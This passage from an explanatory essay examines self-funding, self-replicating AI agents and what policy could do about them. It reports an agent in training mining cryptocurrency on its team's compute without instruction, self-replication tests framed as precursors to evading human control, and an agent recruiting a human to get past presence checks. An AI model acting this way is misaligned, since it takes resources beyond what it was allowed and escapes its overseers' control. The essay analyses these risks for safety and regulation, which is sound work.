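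OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity capabilities, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates its models on all three. Replication is only a "research category", which *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines as an area that could cause severe harm but doesn't yet meet the criteria for tracking. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) doesn't list replication as a separate risk domain either, though it does track models' capacity for stealth.

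The lower priority seems reasonable for copying alone, since a copy that writes permit reports is not a catastrophe. But it also means an agent could probably become self-funding without crossing any threshold in Anthropic's or OpenAI's policy, because running a small business doesn't require the abilities those thresholds cover.

Government evaluators focus more on copying. The UK's AI Security Institute tests for self-replication as a precursor to AI systems evading human control. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) reviews tests from 2025, in which models passed many of the component tasks but didn't yet pose a credible threat. One group of testers concluded that the full ability to self-replicate could emerge within the next few model generations. Several generations have appeared since, so the 2025 results are no longer very reassuring.

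*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tests whether agents copy themselves when an automated process keeps scaling down the services they run, and it lists excessive use of computing as a danger. Passing such a test would show that a model can start a copy, but not that the copy could pay for its own computing.

An Alibaba-affiliated team reports in *Let It Flow* (2025) that an AI agent in training used the team's computing resources to mine cryptocurrency without being instructed to in any task. Axios reported in *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (March 2026) that the team had responded by tightening restrictions and changing its training process.

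### Would such agents ever become common?

Sceptics mainly point to the cost of computing. *On economics of a s i agents*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that safety researchers underrate this constraint, because a dangerous agent needs computing and somebody has to pay for it. But even this post says that self-sustaining pairs of agents and verifiers could plausibly get started from late 2027.

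Qu and colleagues accept that cost is one reason no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet. They argue that cost only delays such agents, because models keep getting more efficient and infrastructure cheaper. These savings make more kinds of work worth doing, but an agent's rivals get them too, so the agent also needs some advantage over its rivals.

An agent also depends on a few companies for its model and its stablecoins, and any of them could cut it off. Qu and colleagues reply that agents could spread across providers and countries, so central control would make them rarer without eliminating them. Agents that lost access to the leading companies' models could still run on models with freely downloadable weights. But they would then compete for customers with agents running on better models, which would make it harder to support themselves.

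Legal liability would deter companies with money to lose, but it would do less to stop someone who releases an agent anonymously, perhaps as an experiment. Qu and colleagues also think a few self-funding agents could matter a great deal, citing early malware, which seemed marginal at first but had lasting effects. The comparison is imperfect because malware runs on computers that other people pay for, while a self-funding agent has to keep finding customers.

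Supporters such as Sigil Wen, who released the Automaton, argue that if these agents are coming anyway, they should be built openly so that researchers can learn from public code and public payments while the sums are still small. Qu and colleagues add that developers have a commercial motive, since an agent that depends less on any one platform loses less when that platform suspends it. But anyone can remove the safeguards from public code. Public code also isn't enough to show how an agent makes its money, which Wen declined to explain.

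### What rules could do, and what they would cost

Controls work best before an agent starts copying itself. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that once copies have spread across many organisations' systems, no single party can shut them all down. Before that, a company can limit the number of copies and their total spending. Crawley and Tanaka also want developers to test gradually larger groups of agents in controlled environments and measure how each group's abilities change with its size. Developers would have to repeat these tests for each new generation of models, which would delay any company that wanted to use thousands of agents at once.

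If an agent causes harm, a court could try to take its money. Qu and colleagues propose enforceable claims on an agent's assets, including the power to freeze or seize them. The companies that issue the main dollar stablecoins can already freeze them. But small agents have little to seize. If a faulty permit report led to a $5,000 fine, the customer could recover at most the few hundred dollars in the agent's wallet. Freezing the wallet could also leave other customers without the reports they had paid for.

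A bond would make more money available to people harmed by an agent. The agent or its backer would deposit, say, $10,000 in advance, and those people could claim from it. At 5% interest, tying up that money would cost $500 a year, which is more than the permit agent's annual surplus of $365. If every copy needed its own bond, the permit agent would have to save for 28 years to start a copy, instead of 300 days. This would slow copying, but it would also exclude nearly all small, honest agents. Compulsory insurance could be cheaper for careful agents if insurers could identify them.

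Qu and colleagues also want people who materially enable an agent or benefit from it to remain liable, especially if they left out required safeguards. Courts already hear claims against the people behind AI systems. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a product liability case against a chatbot's developers after a teenager's suicide. Continuing liability would give developers a good reason to keep a way of shutting their agents down. Full legal personhood for agents could weaken that incentive by letting owners shift the blame. The burden of this liability depends on who counts as enabling an agent. If hosting companies do, they would probably check every customer's identity, including those of students and hobbyists.

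Suppliers could also limit how much computing an agent buys without a person involved. Qu and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns of automated purchases, making fully automated participation more expensive, and requiring human verification in sensitive settings. A limit of $1,000 a month wouldn't affect the permit agent, which spends about $360 on inference and hosting, but three copies sharing an account would exceed it. If each copy had its own wallet, the supplier would have to trace the wallets to a common source, and it might wrongly link unrelated customers.

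Ordinary businesses also let software buy computing without human approval, for example by renting extra servers when a website gets a surge in visitors. If a person had to approve each purchase, some websites would go down before the approval came. A better rule would require an identifiable person or company to be responsible for the account. Checking only that a human is present wouldn't achieve much, because an agent can find a human to help, as Saul did when it asked the founder of a support group to post on its behalf.

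Companies that run models for customers could check the requests they receive for signs of trouble, but this also costs money. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. If a provider passed on a cost of that size, the permit agent would pay another $1.80 a day for inference, and its surplus of $1 a day would become a loss of 80 cents a day.
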